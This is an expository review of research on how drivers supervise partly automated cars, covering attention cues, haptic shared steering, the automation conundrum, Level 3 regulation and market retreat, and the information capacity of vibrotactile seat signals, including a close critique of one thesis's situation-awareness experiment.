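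Monitoring also tracks where drivers look, which doesn't show whether they are thinking about the road. A driver lost in thought may still pass a camera check, just as Louw and Merat's drivers kept looking around in front of a blank screen. Some drivers watch a hazard and still do nothing about it. Keeping watch is also demanding, as Heikoop's drivers found, so people who bought the car to make driving easier may not think automated steering is worth the constant attention it requires.

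### Sound, icons, or light with a vibrating seat

A cue can also help drivers keep watching by showing them where to look. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) compared three ways of doing this. In a simulator, 37 people used a system that drove in heavy motorway traffic at up to 50 km/h. They could use a tablet for news and music whenever they judged that the traffic allowed.

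Each design gave mild warnings when a situation needed attention and strong ones when the driver had to take over. One used only sounds. Another added icons behind the steering wheel that showed what the system had detected. The third added lights along the edges of the windscreen and side windows, on the side where the driver needed to look. The lights were yellow for mild warnings and red for strong ones. The strong warnings also came with two pulses from the front of the seat, meant to prompt braking.

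Van den Beukel and colleagues argue that a vibration feels urgent even when it isn't meant to, which makes touch a poor way to deliver routine information, so the seat stayed still during mild warnings. They also point out that vibration can convey fewer different messages than a display.

| | Sound | Sound and icons | Sound, light and (in strong warnings) vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a purely visual alert at a motorway merge | Not tested | 9 of 22 (41%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
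| Crashed in an emergency | 7 of 48 (14.6%) | 6 of 47 (12.8%) | 10 of 49 (20.4%) |
| Took back control after the car in front left the lane | 9 of 23 (39%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Average time to take back control | 4.3 s | 4.9 s | 5.3 s |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. The light was much easier to notice than the icon, which 13 participants said the steering wheel had blocked. Van den Beukel and colleagues count this as better hazard detection, though strictly speaking, participants detected the alert.

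They also asked SAGAT questions. As the car approached a busy junction, participants perceived more of the relevant traffic with the lights than with the icons. In another scene, the traffic was hovering around the speed at which the system would switch off. With the icons, only 16% of participants understood the problem, compared with 39% with the lights. This difference fell just short of significance, even on a lenient test.

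In the most informative scene, a car overtook illegally on the right. With all three designs, at least 90% of participants knew the car was there and understood that it might cut in, but only 50 to 58% foresaw that they might then have to take over. Many participants therefore reached the first two of Endsley's levels of situation awareness but not the third, and none of the cues made a difference.

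The crash figures go against the hope that combining light and vibration would help in an emergency, but they rest on only three or four crashes, so they can't show that the combination did harm. However, 17 of the 37 participants said that this design caught their attention but was also too much, and its strong warnings startled someone in five cases. Sound, red light and vibration all came at once, so the experiment can't show which of them caused these reactions. Nobody had explained the signals to participants beforehand, either, and drivers who were startled in a first session might respond quickly after a month of use.

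This is useful but modest support for the view that drivers should keep watching. A light in the right place gets people to look, but it is much less clear whether they then cope better.

### Sharing the steering wheel

If drivers lose track of the road because they have stopped steering, another remedy is to keep them steering with the automation's help. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, and the wheel's position steers the car. The driver can feel which way the automation is steering and give way to it or resist.

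The usual design works like a spring, as explained by Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*. The car continually calculates the steering angle that it considers best, and the wheel pulls towards that angle. In the simplest form:

guiding force = stiffness × (car's preferred angle − current angle)

With a stiffness of zero, the driver steers by hand. If the stiffness is so high that no one can overpower the wheel, the car has full control. At any stiffness in between, the driver and the car share control. If the car is steering to hold the lane and the driver swerves left to avoid a van, the driver feels a pull to the right that grows as the wheel turns further, but can still get past the van.

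The right stiffness is a compromise. In an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie that Abbink and colleagues describe, guidance improved lane-keeping by at least 30% and cut the need to look at the road by about 29%. However, when obstacles stood in the middle of the guided path, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it, because they had to steer against the guidance to get around them. A later design tried to avoid this conflict. When something blocks the lane, the wheel loosens around the angle that leads straight into it, making it easier to turn either way, and the car then assists in the direction the driver chooses. In a simulator, this reduced crashes and made drivers respond at least a tenth of a second sooner.

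The clearest test of what happens when the support is wrong comes from Mulder and Abbink (2011), in *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers*. Drivers in a fixed simulator had to swerve around obstacles. In the hardest condition, with 1.4 seconds to collision, they hit the obstacle this often:

| Who was steering | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 21.2% |
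| Driver and car, support working | 15.2% |
| Driver and car, support wrong | 64.7% |
| Car alone, automation wrong | 100% |

The last figure may be true by definition, since a car that steers wrongly with nobody to correct it will always hit the obstacle. Even so, the drivers avoided the obstacle in about a third of the cases where full automation would have hit it, although they barely had time to react. A driver holding a phone would presumably have hit it in all of those cases.

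Faulty support raised collisions by 43.5 percentage points compared with manual steering, while working support lowered them by only 6 points. These numbers imply that shared control beats manual steering as long as the support is wrong in fewer than about 12% of such emergencies. If full automation never hits the obstacle when it works, it beats shared control unless it is wrong in more than about 30% of emergencies. So, at least in this one condition, the case for shared control over full automation depends on the automation being rather poor, and it weakens as the automation improves.

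Keeping drivers involved should have other benefits, such as preserving their skill and awareness over months of use. Abbink and colleagues expected these benefits but said that nobody had proved them. They also noted that researchers had mostly compared shared control with manual driving rather than with automation.

Some Level 2 systems already on sale use a mild form of the idea, letting the driver make small steering corrections within the lane without switching off. Others, including GM's Super Cruise and both Tesla systems in the 2024 ratings, stop steering when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of the first kind were 40 to 48% less likely than owners of the second to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. What owners say may differ from what they do, and people who like to steer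 may choose cars that let them.

### The automation conundrum

Proponents of the second view reject the assumption so far that a driver can be a good supervisor with enough help. Their best-known argument is Endsley's automation conundrum: the more capable and reliable an automated system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on, and the less likely they are to take over successfully when they must.

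A driver who has gone weeks without seeing the car make a mistake will reasonably trust it more and watch it less. The mistakes that remain are the ones the engineers couldn't eliminate. The driver therefore faces the hardest problems with the least preparation, as did the industrial plant operators Bainbridge described.

A U.S. Air Force report on autonomous systems lists the difficulties that together create the conundrum. Software isn't robust enough to work without people, but using it lowers their awareness, and its complexity adds to their workload. Decision aids slow people down, often without making them more accurate. It is also hard to get people to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves in each situation.

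Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a Level 2 system makes ten dangerous errors in a given distance and the driver catches 90% of them, leaving one uncaught. Engineers then cut the system's errors to one, but the driver has relaxed and catches only half. The average number of uncaught errors falls from one to 0.5, so making the system ten times better has only halved them. If the driver had been catching 99% at the start, the same change would have increased uncaught errors fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5.

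Better automation may make driving safer or more dangerous, depending on how fast the driver's attention falls as the car improves. Real-world data on Level 2 suggests that the benefit of automation and the loss of attention roughly cancel out. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes, and Harkey compared it to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. The clearest evidence came from older BMW and Nissan models.

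Endsley's model of how people oversee automation is meant to guide designs that support them better, not to suggest that designers give up on the driver. The second view is that a system shouldn't depend on drivers to do, within seconds and perhaps once in several years, something they have had no reason to prepare for. If attention falls whenever reliability rises, then reminders, lights and vibrating seats have to counter an effect that grows stronger every year. Van den Beukel and van der Voort found in an earlier experiment that drivers who were out of the loop and about 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front hit a broken-down vehicle in 47.5% of unexpected events, a failure rate that a designer would reject in a component.

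### A car that can stop by itself

When the car can't continue and nobody has taken over, the engineering solution is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a reasonably safe stop. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires this manoeuvre. Countries adopted the regulation in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and later extended it to 130 km/h.

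Under this regulation, a car reaching its limits first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the manoeuvre can begin ten seconds after the prompt starts, or sooner after a severe fault. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 108 km/h takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres.

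This would be far too slow for the van, which is only eight seconds away. The regulation therefore separately requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane without the driver's help, at any speed at which the system works. Under the two rules, the car handles sudden hazards itself and asks the driver to take over for things that can wait, such as the end of the motorway. If both rules work, slow takeovers are no longer dangerous, even those in the long tail of takeover times.

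The regulation still requires a driver, who can watch a film but not sleep. The car has to check that the driver is present, belted and awake, by detecting signs such as blinking or deliberate movement.

Stopping is also not always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane with its hazard lights flashing is as much an obstacle to the traffic behind it as the broken-down van. Later versions of the regulation allow the car to change lane during the manoeuvre, which helps if there is a hard shoulder and the sensors still work. At any level of automation, the car must also detect the van before it can brake for it, so not relying on the driver removes the driver's errors but not the car's own.

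### Level 3 cars and driverless taxis in late 2026

The companies that pioneered Level 3 in Europe are giving it up, despite its apparent advantages. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021 and introduced it in Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch videos or play games while it was on, but *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how little use they got from it. Drive Pilot worked only on mapped motorways, in daylight and good weather, in congested traffic and at speeds up to 64 km/h, though Germany later allowed 95 km/h. It cost between 5,000 and 9,000 euros in Germany and 2,500 dollars a year in the United States.

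Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and has since dropped it from the revised EQS. Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer, said that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. Mercedes now plans to improve its Level 2 systems and then go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030.

BMW is not offering its Level 3 system in the facelifted 7 Series either. It blames weak demand but is still developing the technology, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it before it went on sale. An article on all three companies from the same Chinese site, 凤凰网, *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), cites analysts who attribute Level 3's problems to limited operating conditions,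 high cost and infrequent use. Carmakers are also legally responsible while the system is driving, which makes testing more expensive.

None of these reasons is that drivers failed to take over, so the retreat is weak evidence about whether Level 3 is safe. To guarantee safety, the carmakers restricted the systems to conditions that turned out to be too narrow for the systems to sell.

Driverless taxis follow the same logic and have had more success. Waymo carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can advise the cars on request, but no one has to take the wheel quickly. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68% lower than human drivers', but it also called for a better system for tracking safety as the technology spreads.

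That is the best evidence for the second view, and it contrasts sharply with the insurers' findings on partial automation. But the cars differ in more than whether they rely on a human fallback. Waymo's carry far more sensors than an ordinary Level 2 car, and the company maintains them itself and runs them only in areas it has chosen. When Endsley applied the conundrum to cars, the software was still far less capable than human drivers. That is no longer true everywhere, but it remains a fair reason to restrict where a car may go without a human driver.

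Most buyers can instead get Level 2 systems that work on more roads. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a system due in spring 2027 that will steer on approved American highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) with the driver's hands off the wheel. It can change lane, overtake and take exits on its own, whereas IIHS wants drivers to start or confirm every lane change so that they stay involved. At its top speed the car covers 38 metres a second, and the driver is still responsible for spotting hazards.

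## How much information vibration can carry to a driver

Vibration can keep a busy driver informed only if it can convey useful detail about traffic. A driver playing a game on a phone, for example, needs to know that something is blocking the lane and that a car on the left is gaining. Almost anyone can feel a seat vibrate, but it is harder to tell different vibrations apart and remember what each one means while playing. Experiments suggest that most people can manage only a handful.

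### What people can tell apart by touch

In *Vibrotactile Displays*, Petermeijer, de Winter and Bengler (2016) survey the research with automated driving in mind. They list four properties that a designer can vary, and each can stay constant or change during the signal.

| Property | What people can feel | Use for carrying information |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Points at least 4 cm apart, anywhere on the body | Good |
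| Timing | Pulses and gaps as short as 10 milliseconds | Good, though people prefer pulses of 50 to 200 milliseconds |
| Frequency | 0.4 to 1,000 vibrations a second (Hz), with most sensitivity at 250 to 300 Hz | Nine levels at most, and probably fewer while driving |
| Strength | From less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre of movement at the fingertips up to pain at 0.6 to 0.8 mm | Three or four levels at most |

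Frequency and strength are hard to use partly because how fast a vibration feels depends on how strong it is. The cheapest motors, which spin an off-centre weight, make this worse because spinning the weight faster usually raises both frequency and strength.

Varying where the driver feels the vibration looks more promising, although a seat touches some of the least sensitive skin on the body. At 200 Hz, a vibration has to be roughly 60 to 200 times as large for someone to feel it on the abdomen or buttocks as on a fingertip, but motors can easily produce that much movement. If people can distinguish points 4 cm apart, a seat has room for dozens of them.

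Simultaneous vibrations tend to blur. One may hide another, or two may feel like a single vibration between them. Petermeijer, Hornberger and colleagues (2017), in *The Design of a Vibrotactile Seat for Conveying Take-Over Requests*, switched on two motors at once and asked 12 people to press a button if they felt two separate vibrations. In the backrest, participants reported two vibrations more often as the distance between the motors grew from 4 to 20 cm. The seat base showed no such trend. The participants had no other task to distract them. A seat that shows the position of every nearby car would run into this problem in heavy traffic, when the driver most needs to know where each car is.

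### What gets in the way in a car

Engine vibration, a rough road or a thick coat can mask a weak signal. Petermeijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less sensitive to changes in vibration while turning a steering wheel. Sensitivity also declines with age and during long stimulation, over as much as 25 minutes for vibrations at 60 Hz. A driver who leans forward to plug in a phone may lose contact with the backrest.

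Stronger vibration would overcome some of these problems, but it soon becomes annoying or uncomfortable. Another solution is to vibrate a larger area. The receptors that respond best to fast vibration, called Pacinian corpuscles, combine their signals across the skin, so a large patch feels stronger than a small one. A large patch is also more likely to touch a driver who is sitting awkwardly. But large patches leave room for fewer separate locations, so a vibration that fills half the backrest is hard to miss but can't indicate much more than left or right.

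Adding information can also make a signal less useful. In a helicopter study that the survey describes, a single vibration showing pilots which way they should move worked better than a version that added a second vibration to show which way they were moving. Researchers call this problem tactile clutter, which occurs when signals come so close together in space or time that people can't separate or understand them.

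### Left or right

Direction is the simplest thing a seat could convey about traffic. Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017), in *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, tested this with 18 people aged 22 to 78. They compared a static pattern that pulsed on one side of the seat with a moving pattern that swept from one side to the other.

Participants first sat in a stationary simulator and reported what they felt. They then rode in an automated car at 120 km/h until a stopped car appeared seven seconds ahead, when the seat vibrated and they had to change lane in the direction it indicated. On one of the two drives they also did a spoken memory task, repeating the number they had heard two places earlier. The share of correct responses was:

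| | Static pattern | Moving pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting in the simulator | 94% | 89% |
| Automated drive | 87% | 79% |
| Automated drive with memory task | 81% | 74% |

Neither the fall from row to row nor the gap between the columns was statistically significant. Each person felt only four patterns of each type per session, so a single mistake lowered a score by 25 percentage points, and scores varied widely between people. Still, a driver who ignored the seat and guessed would change lane in the right direction half the time, so 74% is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The memory task also stopped as soon as the seat vibrated, whereas a phone game might continue to hold the driver's attention.

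Participants began steering about 200 milliseconds sooner with the static patterns, a significant difference. One likely reason is that a pattern sweeping to the left starts on the right, so for the first 200 milliseconds it feels much like a static signal on the right. Petermeijer and colleagues concluded that seat vibration works well as a warning, but that carmakers should not rely on it alone to tell drivers which way to go.

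Drivers may not notice the direction of a vibration if they don't know it has one. In *Take-over again*, Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017) gave 24 people takeover requests by sound, vibration or both while they did a visual search task. The requests came from the left, the right or both sides, but nobody had told the participants this. They passed a stopped car on the left in 40 of 42 cases when the seat vibrated on the left, and in the same number when it vibrated on the right.

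German law generally forbids overtaking on the right on motorways, so habit alone could explain those choices. But most participants said afterwards that they had not noticed that the requests sometimes came from one side. This was equally true of the beeps and the vibrations, so the result is not evidence against touch specifically. It suggests that a driver absorbed in something else notices the signal but little more about it.

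Both seats vibrated at about 60 Hz, well below the frequencies that people feel best, so better hardware might raise the scores. Moving patterns may also help. Meng, Gray and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Vibrotactile Signals for Forward Collision Avoidance Warning Systems*, put motors on people's hands and waists and asked them to brake when an object ahead suddenly loomed larger. The 16 people in the first experiment braked in 886 milliseconds when the vibration travelled from hands to waist and 915 when it travelled the other way. In another experiment, vibrations that moved towards the body also led to faster responses than static ones. Participants had only one possible response, so they did not have to work out what the movement meant.

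Meng and colleagues also sometimes vibrated the motors when there was no hazard, and participants braked about 30% of the time. This was reasonable, since eight in nine vibrations did come with a hazard, and people would presumably brake much less often if the seat often vibrated when no action was needed. But designers of informing cues can't assume that drivers won't act on a sudden vibration.

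Simple vibration patterns seem to work best on the wrist. *Directional vibrotactile takeover requests on a wrist-worn device*, a simulator study of 20 younger and 20 older adults, reports that static and plain patterns produced faster takeovers than moving ones, and that participants found them more useful. The older adults were slower to react to the vibrations.

### Vibrations that carry a message

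A driver who can feel the direction of a vibration must still know whether it marks a hazard or shows where to steer, and drivers don't always interpret it as the designer intended. Petermeijer and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers given no explanation steered away from a vibration in the wheel. In another experiment, early warnings worked better when the vibration was on the side of the danger, and late warnings worked better when it was on the side drivers should steer towards. Drivers with little time may follow the vibration, while those with more time can look first.

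Huang and Pitts (2022), in *To Inform or to Instruct?*, compared informative and instructional vibration patterns. Forty people rode in a simulated Level 3 car whose seat vibrated to request a takeover. Informative patterns showed where the surrounding vehicles were and what they were doing, while instructional patterns showed which manoeuvre to make. Compared with unpatterned vibration, instructional patterns led to slower responses and harsher acceleration when delivered through only the backrest or only the seat base. Informative patterns did not have these effects.

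That is mildly encouraging for the informing view, although doing no measurable harm is a low standard. A later experiment with hearing and hearing-impaired drivers is less favourable. According to *Assessing Meaningful Visual and Tactile Feedback for Effective Automated Vehicle Takeover*, drivers reacted faster to a plain signal than to either an instructional or an informative one. The experiment used visual signals as well as vibration, so interpreting a message may slow drivers down whichever sense they receive it through.

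The 2025 seat with pulses that sped up as a hazard approached gave the opposite result. Drivers took over about a second sooner when the vibration also showed them how to respond. Nobody has explained the difference, but it may depend on how obvious the patterns are. If so, designers would need to test each set of patterns rather than assume that meaningful vibration helps or hurts in general.

Martinez and Huang (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Meaningful Tactile Display on Perception and Preference*, show how quickly a larger vocabulary becomes complicated. They used 20 motors in a seat and belt to produce six types of signal:

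- directions for turning left, turning right or making a U-turn
- instructions to speed up or slow down
- the position of surrounding vehicles
- a warning that the car was over the speed limit
- a warning that it was closing on the vehicle in front
- a pedestrian crossing from left to right or right to left

Sixteen students studied a manual of the vibration patterns and then interpreted 120 signals during simulated automated drives. They were most accurate with the signals for surrounding vehicles and for navigation, both of which move across the body in a way that resembles the movement they represent. They responded fastest to the pedestrian and closing-distance signals.

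Some of the other patterns were very similar. In the seat base, the front pair of motors pulsed three times for "speed up", the middle pair for "over the speed limit", and the rear pair for "slow down". A driver who misjudged the position by one row could confuse the speeding warning with the instruction to speed up.

The patterns could also take a long time. The less urgent pedestrian signal had five pulses with gaps of two and a half seconds, so it took about 11 seconds. The driver with the phone would reach the van before the signal ended. Students probably recognised it from the first pulse or two, since it began at one end of the belt and no other signal began there.

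### Seven patterns during a phone game

The first phase of *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey's thesis, comes closest to the situation of the driver with the phone. Fourteen students wore an armband with two motors 11 cm apart and spent ten minutes learning seven patterns. They then named the patterns while playing Fruit Ninja, a game of slicing fruit by swiping the screen. They did this once with each of two types of motor, and named 74.5% of the patterns correctly with the larger type (C2) and 79.6% with the smaller (C3).

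The patterns had names such as Jackhammer, which shook both motors together, and Ping Pong, which alternated between them. These names had nothing to do with traffic, so the test measured only whether students could recognise a pattern. Here are the answers for the C2 motors, converted from the thesis's percentages into numbers of students:

| Pattern played | Jackhammer | Laser | Bunny Hop | Passing By | Oncoming | Heartbeat | Ping Pong |
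|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackhammer | **7** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Laser | 0 | **13** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bunny Hop | 0 | 0 | **11** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Passing By | 3 | 0 | 1 | **8** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Oncoming | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **14** | 0 | 0 |
| Heartbeat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **12** | 2 |
| Ping Pong | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **8** |
| All answers | 12 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 15 |

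How much the students learned from each vibration depends on the number of possible patterns as well as the percentage they identified correctly. Someone who gets 75% right with two patterns has learned much less than someone who gets 75% right with seven. Information theory measures the amount learned in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of seven equally likely patterns takes log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

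To find how much got through, start with the uncertainty in a set of answers:

uncertainty = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that went to each name, and Σ is the sum over all seven names. For the 98 answers in the bottom row, the uncertainty is 2.80 bits.

The next step is to calculate the uncertainty that remains for each pattern played. For Jackhammer, seven answers were correct and seven were spread across three other names, which leaves 1.72 bits. All 14 answers for Oncoming were identical, so no uncertainty remains. The average over all seven patterns is 1.01 bits.

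The information transmitted is the difference, 2.80 − 1.01 = 1.79 bits. Since 2^1.79 is about 3.5, the seven patterns carried about as much information as three or four patterns that nobody confused.

Even this is too generous, because in a small sample some of what looks like information is chance. If all the students had guessed at random, the same calculation would still have produced about 0.26 bits on average. Subtracting that leaves about 1.5 bits. A milder correction, which counts only the combinations that actually occurred, leaves about 1.7. Either way, the result is roughly three distinct patterns. Each pattern also came up only once per device, so a student who noticed this could have worked out some answers by elimination. (The C3 scores were slightly higher, but the published answers for two of the seven patterns, Oncoming and Ping Pong, add up to only 93% with those motors,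 so the same calculation isn't possible.)

Suppose the driver needs to know whether the lane ahead is clear or blocked, and whether the left lane is empty or has a car that is falling back, keeping pace or gaining. That makes eight possible situations. If they were equally likely, identifying one would take three bits, almost twice what a single pattern conveyed. The car could send two patterns in a row, but the Heartbeat pattern alone lasted 3.6 seconds.

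### Whether a few cues are enough

Touch can convey more than two motors on an arm allow. When Capallera and colleagues vibrated eight areas of a seat, people touched the matching area on a screen about 92% of the time, which amounts to at least 2.4 bits, or the equivalent of at least five distinct cues. They had no arbitrary code to remember, since they only had to point to where they felt the vibration. Location therefore seems a better basis for informing cues than a set of rhythms, at least when the message is about where something is.

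Supporters of informing cues can also argue that a driver doesn't need a full description of the traffic. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Fitch and colleagues, which Petermeijer and colleagues describe in the survey. Drivers learned one, three or seven alerts that differed in location and rhythm.

| Number of alerts | Named correctly | Responded correctly | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
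| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 s |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 0.92 s |
| 7 | 84% | 95% | 1.22 s |

Fitch and colleagues concluded that a car could use up to three alerts without greatly increasing the driver's workload. The bits calculation supports this. If the wrong answers were evenly spread, three alerts conveyed about 1.4 bits and seven conveyed about 1.8. The four extra alerts added only a third of a bit and slowed drivers by 0.3 seconds. But drivers with seven alerts braked or steered correctly 95% of the time, even when they couldn't name the alert, probably because several alerts called for the same response.

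Pandey took a similar approach and dropped Jackhammer and Passing By, the two patterns that students recognised least well. On the remaining five, the students had scored 83% with the C2 motors and 86% with the C3 motors. These figures are probably a little high, because choosing the best patterns after a test favours those that did well by luck. Pandey wanted to redesign two of the five, Bunny Hop and Ping Pong, but went ahead with them because the pandemic threatened to halt the research. The two had felt very different to Pandey and to most of the pilot participants, many of whom were used to working with vibration. Carmakers' engineers could easily make the same mistake of assuming that patterns they can tell apart will also feel different to drivers.

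Drivers would also have to learn and remember the cues. Petermeijer and colleagues doubt that many would put in the time. Pandey tested students immediately after ten minutes of training, which is far more than most people get with a hire car. A driver who feels the pattern for a closed road twice a year may well have forgotten it by the second time. Common cues, such as one for a car approaching from behind, would be easier to remember, but on a busy motorway they might make the seat vibrate several times a minute.

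People find vibration less annoying than beeps, at least when they feel only a little of it. Participants in *Take-over again* rated it more pleasant than sound. But the 12 people in Petermeijer and colleagues' seat tests felt many vibrations in quick succession, and by the second eight-minute session weaker vibrations were enough to annoy them. Some said they had come to dislike the vibrations. After only a few minutes of use, the students in Pandey's study were neutral about whether the patterns were disruptive, rating them 2.9 out of 5.

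All of this favours a small set of simple cues that indicate only whether something is ahead, on the left or on the right. The driver would then have to look up to find out the rest. A glance at the road and mirrors could reveal the van, the car on the left and how fast it is gaining. But a cue that works by making the driver look up also interrupts the game, which Pandey hoped to avoid.

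## Whether recognising a cue amounts to situation awareness

Suppose the driver with the phone has learned that a certain vibration means "accident ahead", and recognises it when it comes without looking up from the game. The driver may only have remembered what the vibration stands for, although supporters of informing cues think this driver has regained awareness of the road.

The most direct test is the SAGAT experiment in the second phase of Shivam Pandey's thesis, which Pandey finished in 2021 and posted online in March 2026.

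### Five vibrations for five events

Pandey recruited 136 licensed drivers, all students aged 18 to 24. They sat at a desk with a dummy steering wheel and watched a video of a simulated Level 4 drive, so nobody had to supervise the car. Throughout the video, they played Fruit Ninja on a phone that lay on the table. They could glance at the road as often as they liked, as long as they kept playing. Pandey excluded two students who had played the game in the wrong mode and analysed the results of the other 134.

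The drive included five events: an accident, a traffic jam, road construction, an animal on the road and a closed road. Half of the participants wore an armband with two motors that vibrated differently before each event. They had spent ten minutes learning the vibrations and then taken a short recognition test. The other half had no cues but spent ten minutes memorising the list of events, so everyone knew what might happen.

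Pandey also varied when participants answered the questions. Half of each group answered them during the drive, with the video and the game paused, and the other half answered them all at the end. Each event had four questions, one for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and one asking which event it was.

| | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Events identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
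| Looks at the road scene in 16 minutes of driving | 36 (about 2 a minute) | 134 (about 8 a minute) |
| Games played | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Average game score | 120 | 109 |

The differences in events identified and in looks were statistically significant, while those in the game were not. Participants rated their agreement that the vibrations were disruptive at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement. Pandey concluded that vibration can maintain drivers' awareness without distracting them from what they are doing.

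Some of these figures should be read with caution. Pandey counted an event as identified if the participant got either of two similar questions right. The number of looks ranged from 0 to 186 with cues and from 2 to 290 without. A researcher sitting beside each participant counted the looks by watching for head and eyelid movements, so there is no record of how long each look lasted or what the participant took in.

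The game scores can also be interpreted in more than one way. Pandey treats fewer looks at the road as a sign of deeper engagement in the game. Yet participants without cues looked up about every seven seconds and scored about as well as the others. Looking up seems to have had very little effect on scores in this game, so the cues could do little to improve them by reducing how often participants looked up.

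### Which levels of awareness improved

Pandey compared the groups with and without cues separately for each event and level. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cues had no effect. The differences with p-values in bold remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and all of them favoured the group with cues.

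| Event | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Naming the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | **.003** | .034 | .36 | **below .001** |
| Traffic jam | **.007** | **.018** | .10 | **.017** |
| Road construction | .68 | .51 | .065 | .17 |
| Animal on road | .14 | **.018** | .084 | **.003** |
| Closed road | above .99 | .11 | **.003** | **below .001** |

Cues helped participants name four of the five events, but improved only five of the 15 awareness results (three levels for each event). Awareness did not improve on all three levels for any event.

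The gain in awareness was also modest. Pandey's published statistics imply that participants with cues correctly answered about 0.5 more of the four questions per event. The identification scores suggest that naming the event accounts for about 0.2 of that gain, which would leave 0.3 across the other three questions. That is roughly ten percentage points at each level of awareness, compared with about 22 points for identifying the event.

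Pandey suggests that the awareness questions showed less of an effect because there were too few answers. Each question came up only 30 to 80 times in the whole experiment, so some groups answered a given question fewer than ten times. This is a good reason to ignore the results for single questions, but it doesn't explain the results in the table, which pools all the questions at each level. Every participant answered one question per level for each event, so each p-value is based on about 134 answers, as many as for naming the event. Mixing easy and hard questions adds some noise, but the cues still seem to have helped people name events more than they helped them understand or foresee them.

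The closed road is the oddest case, because each level in Endsley's scheme needs the one before it, yet the cue made no difference to perception and a clear difference to projection. Most of that difference came from one of the two projection questions (p = .004, against .26 for the other). This pattern could be chance, but it could also be the result of people reasoning from a name, since anyone who knows that the road is closed can work out, without having seen anything, that the car will have to stop or turn off.

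Road construction showed no significant improvement anywhere. Its cue was the Bunny Hop vibration, which students in the first phase had sometimes confused with Ping Pong, later used as the cue for an animal. Pandey reasonably takes this as evidence that participants relied on the cues for their answers. It also suggests that when a cue was unclear, they knew little else about the road that could help them answer.

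### Where the right answers came from

Pandey had taught participants what each vibration meant, and some of the perception questions asked only about the road conditions. A passenger with their eyes shut could have answered those after hearing the words "traffic jam ahead". They could probably also have guessed that the car was about to slow down, which would count as projection.

The vibration came 25 seconds before the event. For participants questioned during the drive, the screen went blank five seconds later. At 108 km/h, the car would then have been 20 seconds, or 600 metres, from the event, so they can hardly have seen what they were asked about. Their correct answers must have come almost entirely from the vibration, together with common sense and some luck.

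Without cues, the screen went blank one second before the car began to slow down or change lane. The event should have been in view by then, but only for someone who looked up at the right moment. So one group was told the answer in advance and the other had to spot it. The participants with cues had one disadvantage, since they were answering about an event they had not yet reached, but they still did better. However, because the experiment compares being told about an event with having to look for it, it can't show whether being told helps people understand what they then see.

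Pandey chose the 25 seconds to leave time for a possible takeover, including up to 20 seconds for judging the speeds of other cars. That allowance is sensible for a driver who feels a cue and then looks up, but stopping the drive after five seconds removed most of it.

The vibration also signalled when the questions were coming. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) lists as an advantage of SAGAT that people can't prepare for the questions, so they don't pay special attention beforehand. Pandey varied the interval between events at random, but after one or two events a participant could have learned that a vibration meant a blank screen in five seconds, a warning that participants without cues didn't get.

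Participants also never had to act on what they knew. Pandey had no simulator capable of a Level 4 drive, so the study used recordings, which could not include takeovers. Pandey names this as a limitation, along with the small number of answers to each question and the reliance on undergraduates from one university. The cues were always right, so participants never had a reason to check them against the road.

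### What a name supplies and what it leaves out

A good argument for Pandey's conclusion is that knowing what lies ahead is part of situation awareness by any definition, however the driver learns it. A driver who hears about an accident on the radio is better informed than one who doesn't, even though the radio supplied the information. Participants without cues looked up 134 times on average and still failed to identify about a third of the events.

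The knowledge also lasted. Participants questioned during the drive identified 3.94 events on average, and those questioned at the end identified 3.64, a difference that was not significant. Some of those questioned at the end were recalling a vibration from about 20 minutes earlier. They may have identified some events by elimination, since each event happened once and everyone knew the list, but the participants with cues had not forgotten them as soon as they returned to the game.

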